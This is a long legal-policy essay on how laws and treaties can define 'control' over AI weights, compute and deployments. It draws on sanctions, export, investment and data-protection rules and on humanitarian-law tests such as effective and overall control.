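# Defining control over AI model weights, compute and deployments in legal instruments

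## What a definition of control decides, and what there is to control in AI

Control, in law, is a relation between a person or a state and a thing, a group or a system. Legislators and treaty drafters use it to decide who owes a duty and who is responsible for a harm. Laws and draft treaties on AI rely heavily on the word but use it in different senses. One text treats the company that owns a data centre as its controller, while another treats whoever can actually turn the machines off as the controller. The owner and the party able to turn it off are usually the same for a factory or a lorry, but they are often different for an AI model and may be in different countries.

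"Control" has a different meaning in "export controls", which are government restrictions on sending goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. A chip can be a "controlled item" under such rules even when nobody disputes who controls it in the first sense. The two meanings are connected only when a restriction depends on who controls a person or thing, for instance when a licence depends on who owns the buyer.

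### Weights, compute and deployments

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. They are stored as a file, usually a very large one, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Because copying the file leaves the original in place, two parties can each have complete control of their own copy and none over the other's, which is not how ownership of a machine works. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file for anyone to download. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can then recall all existing copies, and the developer cannot make users adopt a fix. A company that keeps the weights private and hosts the model itself can fix it for every customer at once.

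Compute is the chips and data centres on which developers train and run models, together with the processing capacity that this hardware supplies. Chips are physical property that can be guarded in one place, and an hour of a chip's time spent on one job can't be used for another. In a deal described below, one purchase of about a million chips cost $35 billion, and the chips draw roughly a gigawatt of power. But a customer on another continent can rent the capacity over a network (lawyers call this remote access), so a clause about compute has to make clear whether it covers the chips, the capacity or both.

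A deployment is a model or an AI system put to use. A company may run it on its own servers and let others reach it through an API, an interface that lets software send requests, or it may be installed on the customer's machines. Either way, a deployment includes more than the model. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, gives the example of a coding agent. The model can write a command that deletes database records, but the tools and permissions that somebody else has configured determine whether the command runs.

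Lawyers have begun to divide AI in a similar way. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), in a law review article on openness in AI, treat compute, weights, data and source code as separate components. The separation is useful to drafters because an order to return something makes sense for leased chips but very little sense for weights that strangers have already downloaded.

### The parties between the chip and the user

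The company that owns AI chips may differ from those that design and use them. The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, citing the Financial Times, describes an extreme case. Google developed the chips with Broadcom. Compute SPV, a company created for the purpose, buys them with money from outside investors, mainly Apollo and Blackstone, and leases them to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Broadcom covers about $30 billion of the price if Anthropic stops paying. Google has turned to companies that used to specialize in cryptocurrency mining for buildings and electricity, among them TeraWulf, whose 360-megawatt site is in New York.

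The next parties are the cloud company and the tenant that rents its capacity. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) notes that nearly all AI deployments depend on firms such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud for computing, storage and networking. The model developer trains the model. A reseller may offer the model to customers under the developer's name or build it into its own product. A deployer adapts the model to some purpose and puts it into use, and a user types the requests. One chain may contain several deployers, in sequence or side by side, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026).

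One firm can fill several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research lab, a supplier of models and the deployer of a chatbot. A clause that puts a duty on "AI companies" or "cloud companies" will therefore apply to some firms in roles the drafter did not consider.

Each party and each copy of a model is also located in a particular country. AWS sells access to other firms' models through its Bedrock service, and the *Data protection* page of Bedrock's documentation describes one account per model supplier in every region where the service operates. A model offered in several regions may therefore be running in several countries, under several sets of laws, while its developer has one head office.

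Nobody controls such a chain from end to end. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* concludes that putting the whole burden on one party makes that party liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. Spreading the burden can also fail. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that software suppliers have at times pushed risk management onto end users, who had little practical means of doing it.

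### One model in the hands of four parties

A 2026 lawsuit shows how a model's weights, chips and use can be divided among different parties. Since March 2025 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic and Palantir, a defence software contractor, had announced an arrangement of this kind in November 2024. Claude would run in Palantir's secure environment, with support from AWS. In such an arrangement, Amazon owns the chips or leases them, and the working copy of the weights is in the contractor's environment.

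Anthropic writes the rules for using its models, and its policy for the Department forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But the policy was "a purely contractual limit", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see the Department's prompts. Once the model was running on military systems, the company could not "access, alter, or shut down" it. The Department and its contractors held the power to end the deployment. After Anthropic refused to drop the two restrictions, the Department used that power, and in March 2026 its chief information officer told every component to remove the company's products within 180 days.

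The litigation over Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk raised the question of who controlled Claude Gov. In a memorandum written to justify the designation, an Under Secretary warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The court found nothing in the record to explain how Anthropic could access a deployed model, and the government backed away from the claim. In August 2026 the court set the designation aside, partly because the statute (10 U.S.C. § 3252) covers sabotage and subversion by an "adversary", and a supplier openly insisting on its contract terms did not fit that description.

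A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, that statute reaches "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the judges held by two votes to one that training restrictions into Claude was manipulation, whatever the motive. Neither statute defines control as such, but the two rulings clearly show how much a definition decides, since the company and the model were the same and only the wording of the risk differed. The rulings are also consistent on the facts, because Anthropic had great influence over the model before delivery and almost none afterwards. A definition of control therefore needs to specify the moment at which it applies.

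### Ownership, possession and four neighbouring ideas

Much of the muddle over control comes from using it as a loose synonym for one of six narrower ideas:

- Ownership is legal title, which Compute SPV has in the chips that Anthropic leases.
- Possession is having the thing in hand, as anyone does who has downloaded an open-weight model, whatever the licence permits.
- Custody is holding a thing for someone else, as AWS does when it copies a supplier's model software into Bedrock accounts that AWS runs and the supplier cannot enter.
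- Access is the ability to reach or use a thing without holding it, like that of a customer who sends prompts to a hosted model and never receives the weights.
- Authority is a recognised right to decide, such as Anthropic's contractual right to forbid certain uses of Claude Gov.
- Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make and enforce rules, which the United States has over a data centre in New York no matter who owns the chips inside.

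Any of these can exist without the others. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for AWS to look for breaches of the model supplier's use policies as well as its own, so the company that writes a policy need not be the one that polices it. A model's location is also a weak guide to who controls it. TechRadar's *Five questions to test whether an AI stack is truly under your control* warns that a model can sit in a domestic data centre while the essential decisions are still made elsewhere, and advises firms to find out who operates the encryption keys, the identity system and the logs.

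A drafter can define control as any one of the six items on the list or a combination of them, with or without a further power such as the ability to retrain the model or shut it down.

### The jobs a definition can do

A definition of control most often places a duty on someone. The EU's AI Act does this, mostly without using the word "control". It defines a "deployer" as the party that uses an AI system "under its authority", and a "provider" as the party that develops a system and supplies it under its own name or trademark. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, applied these definitions case by case, and its coding rules assign these roles by activity rather than by firm. An employer that runs a system on its staff is the deployer, and a provider that tests its own system before release is the deployer for that test.

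A definition of control can also determine whether one party's conduct is attributed to another. If a militia commits a crime with weapons and advice from a foreign state, a court may have to decide whether that state controlled the militia closely enough for the crime to count as the state's own. The same question arises if the militia picks its targets with an AI system that the state supplied.

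The last use of a definition of control is to identify transfers that need permission. A regulator wants to know when an item passes to a new holder, so that the exporter can apply for a licence beforehand. Shipping a chip abroad is easy to classify and sending a file of weights to a foreign server is nearly as easy, but giving a foreign customer a login is much harder.

A test that suits one of these jobs may be useless for another. Possession works fairly well for transfers, because an exporter knows when a file leaves its premises. But if a legislator used possession to decide who must correct a dangerous flaw in Claude Gov, the duty would fall on the contractor that hosts the copy. The contractor can take the model offline but did not train it, and the company able to train a better one would have no duty.

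The power to shut a system down is a sensible basis for a duty to stop it in an emergency, but it would be an absurd test for attribution. A cloud company can cut off any tenant, so it would be responsible for everything its tenants do. A strict attribution test, which requires a state to have directed the particular operation, would not work as a trigger for licensing. The authorities could not apply it until the recipient had used the weights, and by then it would be too late to recall the copies.

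### Formal and functional tests

A definition of control can use a formal or a functional test, whatever the definition's purpose. A formal test can be met by a fact on record, which may be title, location, a percentage of shares, or an act listed in the legal text, such as shipping an item across a border. A functional test depends on the actual ability to direct, use or stop the thing, regardless of what is on record. Formal tests are generally easier to apply than functional tests, but also easier to evade.

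A financing vehicle with no AI business of its own holds title to about a million of the leased chips, but Anthropic uses them, so who controls them depends on whether the definition is based on title or use.

A definition of control can combine formal and functional elements. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a formal register of who holds each layer of a deployed system, from the compute up to the records of the system's conduct. It adds a functional limit, under which registration alone does not make an owner responsible for layers it cannot control.

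Functional tests need facts that may be private and may change. Anthropic also rents data centre clusters in Memphis, Tennessee, from SpaceX. In May 2026, Telegraph India's *Elon Musk says SpaceX signed six-month Colossus AI lease agreement with Anthropic* reported that, according to SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, either side could leave on 90 days' notice, and that Musk said SpaceX "might need it back at some point". By October the terms had changed. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared the two companies' filings and found that, under Anthropic's newer one, neither party could give notice before January 2027, so the earliest exit was in April. SpaceX was still the lessor, but the earliest date it could take the machines back had moved about five months later. Only Anthropic had filed the amendment, so a regulator who read only SpaceX's filings would not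 have learned the new date.

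## Choosing between a formal and a functional test

A drafter who knows what a definition of control is for still has to decide what facts will satisfy it. Existing law on sanctions, exports, foreign investment and personal data offers nearly every option, and courts and agencies adjusted several of them in 2026. The choice is easier to make in four steps:

1. Name the job. The definition may place a duty, attribute conduct or trigger a licence. A text that does two of these may need two definitions.
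2. Estimate the cost of each kind of mistake. A test catches too much if it covers people who can't direct the thing, and too little if it misses people who can.
3. Ask who must apply the test, and when. A bank clerk with a payment waiting needs an answer in minutes, while a court deciding whether a state had effective or overall control of a militia can take years and hear witnesses.
4. Pick a formal test, a functional test or a combination.

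### The cost of writing a rule and of applying a standard

Steps two and three have a well-developed theory behind them, which distinguishes rules from standards. The legislator fixes the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 100 km/h. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, gets its content afterwards, when a judge decides whether a driver complied. Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret and apply, both for people planning what to do and for judges.

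A legislator drafts a test once, but others must apply it in every case, so the choice of test depends heavily on the number of cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency needs 2,000 hours to settle on an ownership threshold and 200 hours to write a functional clause. Checking a company takes half an hour under the threshold and 20 hours under the clause. The threshold takes 1,800 more hours to write but saves 19.5 hours per check, so it takes less time overall from the 93rd check, which a large bank would reach within a morning.

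Mistakes can reverse the result. Suppose the threshold gives the wrong answer in 5 percent of cases and the functional clause in 1 percent. The threshold then produces 0.04 extra mistakes per check. If a mistake does harm equivalent to more than about 490 hours of work (the 19.5 hours the threshold saves per check, divided by 0.04), the functional clause is the better choice however many checks there are. It therefore makes sense to estimate the harm from mistakes before counting cases.

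Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to act as the law intends if they can easily find out in advance what it requires. This point is nearly decisive for licences to export model weights, because nobody can recall the weights once they have been exported.

Formal tests mostly work like rules and functional tests like standards, but they don't correspond exactly. Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A functional test can come with enough worked examples to give most people their answer in advance, as the US test for foreign investment does.

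### Ownership as the whole test

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that runs financial sanctions, uses a very formal test. Americans must freeze the property of a "blocked" person. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), an entity is also blocked if blocked persons together own "directly or indirectly, 50 percent or more" of it. If they control the entity but own less than that, the rule doesn't block it, though their control is a reason for caution and OFAC may list the entity later.

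The rule tests whether a company is owned "indirectly" by checking each link in the ownership chain separately, without multiplying percentages. If a listed firm, A, owns 50 percent of B, and B owns 50 percent of C, A's economic share of C is 25 percent. The rule still covers C, because B counts as a blocked person in its own right and its half of C therefore counts in full. If C owns half of D, the rule covers D as well, even though A's economic share of D is only 12.5 percent.

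If A sells one percent of B and keeps 49 percent, both B and C fall outside the rule. C falls outside even if B owns all of it, which gives A a 49 percent economic share in C, nearly double the share that was enough before. A may also keep a veto over B's budget and the right to appoint its chief executive. On any ordinary understanding A still runs B, but the ownership test does not count this as control.

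The argument for such a crude line is that thousands of banks and traders can apply it without asking for anyone's opinion. The Commerce Department copied the test for that reason. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties that American exporters may not supply with specified goods without a licence. The restrictions used to exclude a listed company's legally separate subsidiaries unless they were also named on the list, so a company could evade them simply by registering a new subsidiary.

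BIS published the Affiliates Rule on 30 September 2025 to close that gap. *BIS Suspends Affiliate Entities Rule for One Year* (Miller, 2025) quotes the rule as extending the restrictions to "any entity that is at least 50 percent owned directly or indirectly" by listed parties. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies with stakes of 30 and 20 percent, which together reach the threshold. Board seats and management rights don't count toward it. If several listed parties own a company, it faces the strictest restrictions that apply to any of them, even if that party has a smaller stake than the others.

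According to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026), an exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence. A formal test is harder to apply when the record it relies on is hard to obtain, and many countries have no public record of who owns a private company.

The rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended it from 10 November 2025, under a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on rare earth mineral exports. The rule was due to return on 10 November 2026, but BIS extended the suspension the day before, through 10 January 2027, without changing the rule's text, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10,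 2027* (2026) notes that BIS gave no substantive reason, but the new date matches the extended truce.

In December 2026, the Entity List restrictions still don't automatically cover a subsidiary that a listed company owns outright. Other controls may cover it, such as the headquarters and ultimate-parent tests for advanced chips. A drafter who wants to incorporate the Affiliates Rule by reference should copy out its wording instead, because the rule may not be in force when the new text takes effect.

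OFAC has meanwhile made its own test less clear-cut. Its *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) covers blocked people who give up property only on paper. One oligarch, for example, transferred a private jet to a trust for his wife and kept flying in it. OFAC lists warning signs, including a sale to a relative, an odd price and a transfer close to the date of the sanctions, and tells firms to weigh all the circumstances. In June 2025, it had already imposed a penalty of about $216 million on GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm that managed an oligarch's investment through his nephew.

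The law firm Davis Polk objects that OFAC has expanded a narrow exception for secretly retained ownership into a broad test of influence without acknowledging the change. The guidance gives no example of how a firm can resolve a warning sign, and many of the signs have innocent explanations. For example, rich people put assets in trust for their children whether or not they face sanctions. Davis Polk adds that OFAC penalised firms that had relied on legal advice based on the published rule.

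OFAC maintains that the guidance supplements the 50 percent rule and that a sham transfer never ended the owner's interest. This is convincing for the jet, because its use had not changed, but less so for a trust or company that a blocked person merely influences, because the 50 percent rule had appeared not to cover that case.

### Ownership or control in EU sanctions

EU sanctions law has included both tests in its text from the start. A bank must freeze the assets of a company that a listed person owns or controls. In its guidance on applying sanctions, the Council of the European Union (2024) sets the ownership threshold at 50 percent or more and lists eight signs of control. Any one of these signs is enough "unless the contrary can be established on a case by case basis". They include the right to appoint or remove most of the board, and the power to exercise a dominant influence without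 a formal right to do so.

The 49 percent holder with a veto and the right to appoint the chief executive would probably fail this test. But a bank could establish that only by reading the shareholders' agreement, which it may never have seen. In a similar case in the guidance, a listed person holds 40 percent of a company and the other shareholders hold 10 percent each. The guidance states only that this "may warrant further analysis".

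Some of the eight signs are far too broad. One is the right to use all or part of a company's assets. Read literally, it would make Anthropic the presumed controller of Compute SPV, which leases chips to Anthropic, and most tenants the presumed controllers of their landlords. This part of the guidance is tolerable only because the presumption can be rebutted.

Even the formal half of the test caused problems. Akin Gump's *EU Publishes New Best Practices Guidance* (2024) records that the threshold in the guidance was "more than 50%" until July 2024. Whether exactly 50% is enough matters for every joint venture split equally between two owners. According to Ellex's *At Lithuania’s initiative, the CJEU shapes legal practice*, Germany considered exactly 50% insufficient to presume control of a company's funds.

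The EU put a Belarusian national on its sanctions list on 17 December 2020, and the next day two Lithuanian banks froze the assets of EM System, a company in which that person held 50 percent. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-84/24* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the banks had to presume that the person controlled the company. The judges reasoned that sanctions depend on speed and surprise, so whoever applies them needs clear criteria and some presumptions about how companies make decisions. The company must still have a chance to show that the listed person doesn't actually control its funds.

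Two judgments of 21 May 2026 show that the functional half of a test can reach a person whom no ownership threshold, however low, would cover. Mondaq's *European Court Of Justice Confirms That Trust Structures Cannot Shield Sanctioned Assets* describes four Italian companies held through a trust in Bermuda. The trust's creator had been formally excluded from its beneficiaries shortly before the EU added him to its sanctions list, so on paper he had no stake. The court held that control includes actual power over assets, even without any legal or ownership link.

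In September the same court limited that breadth. Lithuania had frozen the funds of Inter Rao Lietuva, an electricity supplier with indirect Russian state shareholders, because it concluded that the President of Russia controlled the company. The authorities relied partly on the nature of Russia's political system. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-147/25* (2026) that autocracy alone does not prove control over a particular company. Mondaq's *CJEU Clarifies The Evidential Threshold For Establishing Control Under EU Restrictive Measures* explains that informal control can count, but the authority needs direct evidence of it or a specific and consistent body of circumstantial evidence.

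A drafter who wants AI rules to cover every AI company in a rival state should explicitly base them on location or place of incorporation. A functional test of government control would require evidence about each company, and that state's government is unlikely to help collect it.

### The power to decide

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. Its jurisdiction depends largely on whether a foreign person gains control. The regulation *§ 800.208 Control* (eCFR) defines control as "the power, direct or indirect, whether or not exercised" to decide important matters affecting the business. It lists ten such matters, including moving a research facility, setting the policy on confidential technical information and dismissing employees who have access to critical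 technology.

Small shareholders can meet this test. In the regulation's examples, a private equity fund with 7 percent of the votes and the right to terminate significant contracts has control, as does an investor with 9 percent and a veto over the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13 percent, one board seat out of seven and only standard protections for minority shareholders does not. The 49 percent holder who fell outside OFAC's rule would have control here on several grounds.

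Because of the words "whether or not exercised", the Committee does not have to prove that an investor has ever interfered. This suits a review that takes place before anything has happened, but a test based on those words would be as unsuitable for attribution as one based on the power to shut a system down.

On the arithmetic above, a functional test is justified here because specialists apply it to one deal at a time and a wrong clearance can hand over technology for good. The test does create uncertainty, since almost any contractual right might count as power over something important. The regulation reduces that uncertainty with eight worked examples and a list of six minority protections that do not amount to control by themselves, such as the right to buy more shares to avoid dilution.

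EU data protection law uses an even more functional test, with no ownership element. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "controller" is whoever "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data, alone or jointly with others. A "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. If a company labeled a processor in a contract starts deciding for itself what the data is for, the GDPR treats it as a controller for that processing.

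Two Court of Justice rulings, both under the earlier directive with the same definition, show how far the functional test reaches. In 2018, in *Wirtschaftsakademie*, the court held that an organisation with a Facebook fan page was a joint controller of the visitor data that Facebook collected there, although the organisation received only anonymous statistics. By choosing which audiences to measure, the organisation had helped to set the purpose of the processing. In 2019, in *Fashion ID*, the court held that a clothing retailer with a Facebook "Like" button on its website was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with it later. The court divided control by operation, which is useful for AI deployments, where several companies each make some of the decisions.

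Nobody can contract out of this test, but people may not know which role they have under it. A German regulator ordered the fan page offline in November 2011, and the court did not rule on who was a controller until June 2018. Such a delay is a nuisance when the duty is to protect data, but it would be unworkable for an operator who had to find out during an emergency whether they were responsible for shutting down a model.

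### Combining the two

Most of the laws above are mixtures, and the mixtures differ in who has to do the hard part.

With a bright line and a catch-all, everyone can settle the easy cases by looking up a number, and the functional test is needed only for the rest. The risk, which Davis Polk identified in OFAC's guidance, is that the catch-all makes the line useless because firms have to investigate everybody. The legislator has two good ways to limit this risk. It can let only the authorities apply the catch-all, and require them to publish a decision before anyone else has to act on it. Or it can apply the catch-all to private firms at once but excuse honest mistakes. Most EU sanctions regulations contain such a clause, according to the Council of the European Union. Under it, a firm isn't liable if it did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was infringing the regulations.

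Under a rebuttable presumption, the formal fact decides the matter provisionally, and the party it counts against can prove that the reality is otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the party with the best information, since EM System knew its own voting arrangements and its banks did not. It also harms innocent parties until their rebuttal is heard, which can take years. EM System's assets were frozen in December 2020, and its challenge was still before the Lithuanian courts in March 2026. A presumption therefore needs a deadline for hearing the rebuttal, especially where a few months' delay can ruin a business.

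Drafters can also use both kinds of test in the same law, for different purposes. In the US investment regulations, eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* defines the term as a voting interest of 25 percent or more. That figure helps investors with foreign government backing determine on their own when they must notify the Committee in advance. The functional definition of control, which is more flexible, helps officials determine what the Committee may review.

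A law might forbid developers to send the weights of advanced models, without a licence, to any company that a listed party controls. If the control test misses a case, the transfer cannot be undone, while an unnecessary licence application delays it by some weeks. The developer's own staff must apply the test before the transfer, with little knowledge of the customer's internal affairs. These conditions favour a low ownership threshold, perhaps 25 percent instead of 50, with a right to rebut the presumption of control before the licensing authority. The lower threshold would cover a 49 percent holder but not a 9 percent holder with a veto, so the law also needs a catch-all for board and veto rights that the developer knows about, and a duty to ask the customer about them.

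The answer changes if the same law requires somebody to shut down a dangerous deployment. An ownership threshold would put this duty on the investors in a financing vehicle, who have no access to the machines. The duty has to fall on whoever can actually stop the system, but there is no time to litigate who that is during an incident. The law can require the companies involved to name the responsible party before deployment and to demonstrate that it can shut the system down. The functional test is then done once, in advance, and leaves a formal record to rely on later.

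## Control over armed groups and territory in humanitarian law

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict and protects the people affected by it. It has relied on functional tests of control for more than a century, but its treaties mostly leave "control" undefined. Judges have therefore had to define the term case by case and have given it several meanings.

Without such tests, a state could escape its duties in a territory by having no right to be there. Rikhof and Cocan (2019), in *Control in International Law*, quote a 1971 opinion of the International Court of Justice on Namibia, which South Africa kept running after losing any legal title to it. The court held that "physical control of a territory, and not sovereignty or legitimacy of title" made a state liable.

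Rikhof and Cocan examined 33 treaties on cross-border crime and found that 13 refer to control. In seven, the term means control of the treaty's own subject matter, such as aircraft, ships or drugs. The other six take the concept from fields like IHL, so any disagreements about it in those fields carry over.

### Two questions about a foreign-backed rebel group

Most provisions of the 1949 Geneva Conventions apply only to conflicts between states. The type of conflict largely determines which rules apply, according to *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Customary law has narrowed the gap between the rules for international and non-international conflicts. *Geneva, We Have a Problem* (Hrnjaz and Radončić, 2023) cites the lawyer Marco Sassòli's count, by which at least 136 of 161 customary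 rules apply in both, though the status of some of those rules is disputed.

The biggest remaining difference is how captured fighters are treated. A soldier captured in an international conflict is normally a prisoner of war, whom the enemy can't prosecute merely for fighting. A rebel captured in a civil war has no such immunity and may face trial for treason or murder.

When a foreign state backs rebels in a civil war, lawyers have to decide whether the war has become an international conflict and whether the rebels' crimes are legally the state's own acts (attribution). Courts have answered both questions by asking whether the state controls the group, but no treaty defines how much control is enough for either.

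### Nicaragua and effective control

In the 1980s the United States supported the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua sued the United States in the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, and argued that the contras' killings, torture and kidnappings were acts of the United States.

In the 1986 judgment, the court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN, a contra force. The evidence that it commanded the force was weaker. Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, stated in an affidavit that the CIA had told the force in 1983 not to destroy farms and crops, then told it to do so a year later. Nicaragua also pointed out that every offensive followed new American funding. The judges accepted that an offensive might have to wait for funds, but not that the United States had planned each offensive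 it paid for.

The court first asked whether the contras were so dependent on the United States, and so controlled by it, that they amounted to an American organ, in which case everything they did would count as American conduct. A congressional committee had reported that the only control available to the United States was to stop the aid. The judges saw this as a potential for control and asked how far the United States had used it. They also noted that the contras had fought on even though Congress authorised no military aid after 1 October 1984, so the evidence did not show complete dependence. The court did not treat an unused power as sufficient, whereas a power counts under the American rules on foreign investment "whether or not exercised".

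On the particular crimes, the judges held that American participation in financing, training and supplying the contras, in choosing targets and even in "the planning of the whole of its operation" was not enough by itself. Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations during which the crimes took place.

That paragraph of the judgment has caused trouble ever since because it contains two tests. Under one, responsibility depends on whether the United States "directed or enforced" the criminal acts; under the other, it depends on whether the United States controlled the operations during which they happened. A state that commands a raid but never orders the murders committed during it would avoid responsibility under the first test but not the second.

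The court still held the United States responsible for its own conduct. It attributed to the United States the acts of Latin American operatives whom US agents paid, instructed and supervised, including the mining of Nicaraguan ports. It also found that the United States had encouraged violations of humanitarian law by supplying the contras with a CIA manual that advised them on "neutralizing" judges and officials.

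### Tadić and overall control

Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, stood trial for crimes committed in Bosnia in 1992. Some of the charges were for "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions, war crimes that can occur only in international conflicts. The Yugoslav army had formally withdrawn from Bosnia on 19 May 1992, so these charges depended on whether the Bosnian Serb army was still fighting on Yugoslavia's behalf after that date. The trial judges applied the effective control test, found that the Bosnian Serb army was not, and acquitted Tadić of those charges.

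On appeal, the prosecutors argued that the effective control test from *Nicaragua* was for the responsibility of states and had no bearing on a criminal trial. This argument would have let the judges avoid a conflict with *Nicaragua*, but the Appeals Chamber of the ICTY (1999), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, rejected it. The chamber reasoned that IHL has no criteria of its own for deciding when a group acts for a state, so a court must borrow them from the law of state responsibility, and the criteria "must be the same" for both purposes. It therefore had to argue that the *Nicaragua* test was wrong.

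Its main argument distinguishes individuals from organised groups. If a state hires one person to kidnap an official, a court can attribute the crime to the state only with proof that the state gave specific instructions or publicly approved the act afterwards. A rebel army has a chain of command and rules, and its members normally obey, so whoever controls the group as a whole doesn't need to instruct each member.

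The chamber compared this with a state's liability for its own soldiers, which applies even when they disobey orders. In the *Youmans* case of 1926, a claims commission held Mexico responsible for soldiers who had orders to protect a group of Americans and instead took part in killing them.

The ICTY's definition of overall control requires a state to finance, train, equip or otherwise support an armed group, and also to have a role in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military activity. It does not require the state to order particular crimes.

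The earlier cases the chamber relied on support this test unevenly. In *Yeager*, an arbitral tribunal held Iran responsible, without requiring proof of specific instructions, for revolutionary guards who forced Americans out of their home. But those guards were doing police and customs work inside Iran with the new government's acceptance. In *Loizidou*, the European Court of Human Rights relied on the large number of Turkish troops in northern Cyprus, and the chamber conceded that the question there was somewhat different. The closest match, the German judgment in *Jorgić*, involved the same Bosnian Serb forces but concerned whether the conflict was international. The precedents therefore support overall control more strongly as a test for classifying conflicts than as a test for attributing crimes to states.

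### Article 8 and the Bosnian Genocide judgment

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished its articles on state responsibility in 2001. An early draft attributed people's conduct to a state if they were "in fact acting on behalf of" it. Article 8 of the final text covers people acting "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state in carrying out the conduct. Proof of any one of the three is enough.

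The article does not define control. The commission's commentary requires that the state directed or controlled the specific operation and that the wrongful conduct was an integral part of it. The commentary leaves the degree of control to be judged on the facts of each case. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law.

The International Court of Justice returned to the subject in 2007, when it decided Bosnia's case against Serbia over the massacre at Srebrenica. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys there in July 1995. The government in Belgrade had paid many of the Bosnian Serb army's officers and supplied much of its equipment.

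The court applied its two steps again. It first held that treating a group as a state organ requires "a particularly great degree of State control" (quoted in Carron 2018, *When is a conflict international?*). The Bosnian Serb leaders had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy, which suggested some autonomy. The court then asked whether Belgrade had effective control of each operation under Article 8, and found no proof that Belgrade had ordered or directed the massacre. It refused to relax this test for genocide.

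The judges rejected overall control as a test of state responsibility because they thought it stretched the link between a state's organs and its responsibility almost to breaking point. But they accepted that it might well be suitable for deciding whether a conflict was international, which they regarded as a different question.

The court nevertheless found that Serbia had breached its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide. It based this duty on a state's capacity to influence the people likely to commit genocide. Serbia had that capacity and did not try to use it. The court ordered no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that trying would have prevented the genocide.

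### One massacre under both tests

Suppose state A pays and arms rebels fighting the government of state B, and helps them plan an offensive. During the offensive, a rebel brigade captures a town and shoots 200 prisoners. Nobody in state A ordered the shooting or knew it would happen.

State A has overall control because it both supports the rebels and helps plan their campaigns, so the conflict is international. State B must consider whether the rebels it captures qualify as prisoners of war, and a court may convict the brigade's commander of a grave breach.

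Attribution of the massacre takes two more steps. If the rebels have other sources of money and ignored state A's advice last year, they are not completely dependent on it. State A helped plan the offensive as a whole but did not direct the attack on the town, so it did not have effective control of that operation either. On the approach of the International Court of Justice, the massacre is not state A's act. Small changes in the facts change the answers:

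| What state A does | Is the conflict international (overall control)? | Is the massacre state A's act (dependence or effective control)? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays and arms the rebels | No | No |
| Also helps plan their campaigns | Yes | No |
| Also commands the attack on the town | Yes | Probably, if the shooting was an integral part of the attack |
| Uses a completely dependent group as its instrument | Yes | Yes, along with everything else the group does |

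The two courts disagree only about the second row. Under the reasoning in *Tadić*, the answer there would be yes in both columns.

### Whether the two tests can coexist

Many lawyers now accept that the two tests serve different purposes, as the 2007 judgment suggested. CCDCOE's *International armed conflict*, a page by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, reports a consensus that overall control is the right test for classifying conflicts. New Zealand's military manual is one exception, as it uses effective control for that purpose too.

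The threshold for classifying a conflict can differ from the threshold for attributing crimes to a state because mistakes in each have different consequences. A court that classifies a conflict too narrowly deprives prisoners and civilians of protection, whereas the risk in attributing crimes too broadly is holding a state responsible for acts it neither wanted nor directed.

The conflict between A and B is international because the rebels fight on state A's behalf. It still seems odd to treat them as fighting for state A when they take the town but for themselves when they shoot the prisoners an hour later. According to Hrnjaz and Radončić, Sassòli objects that a state could be a party to an international conflict without being responsible for violations by the force that made it a party. The ICRC's commentary on the Geneva Conventions avoids this problem by using overall control both to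 classify the conflict and to decide whether the state is responsible for the force's violations.

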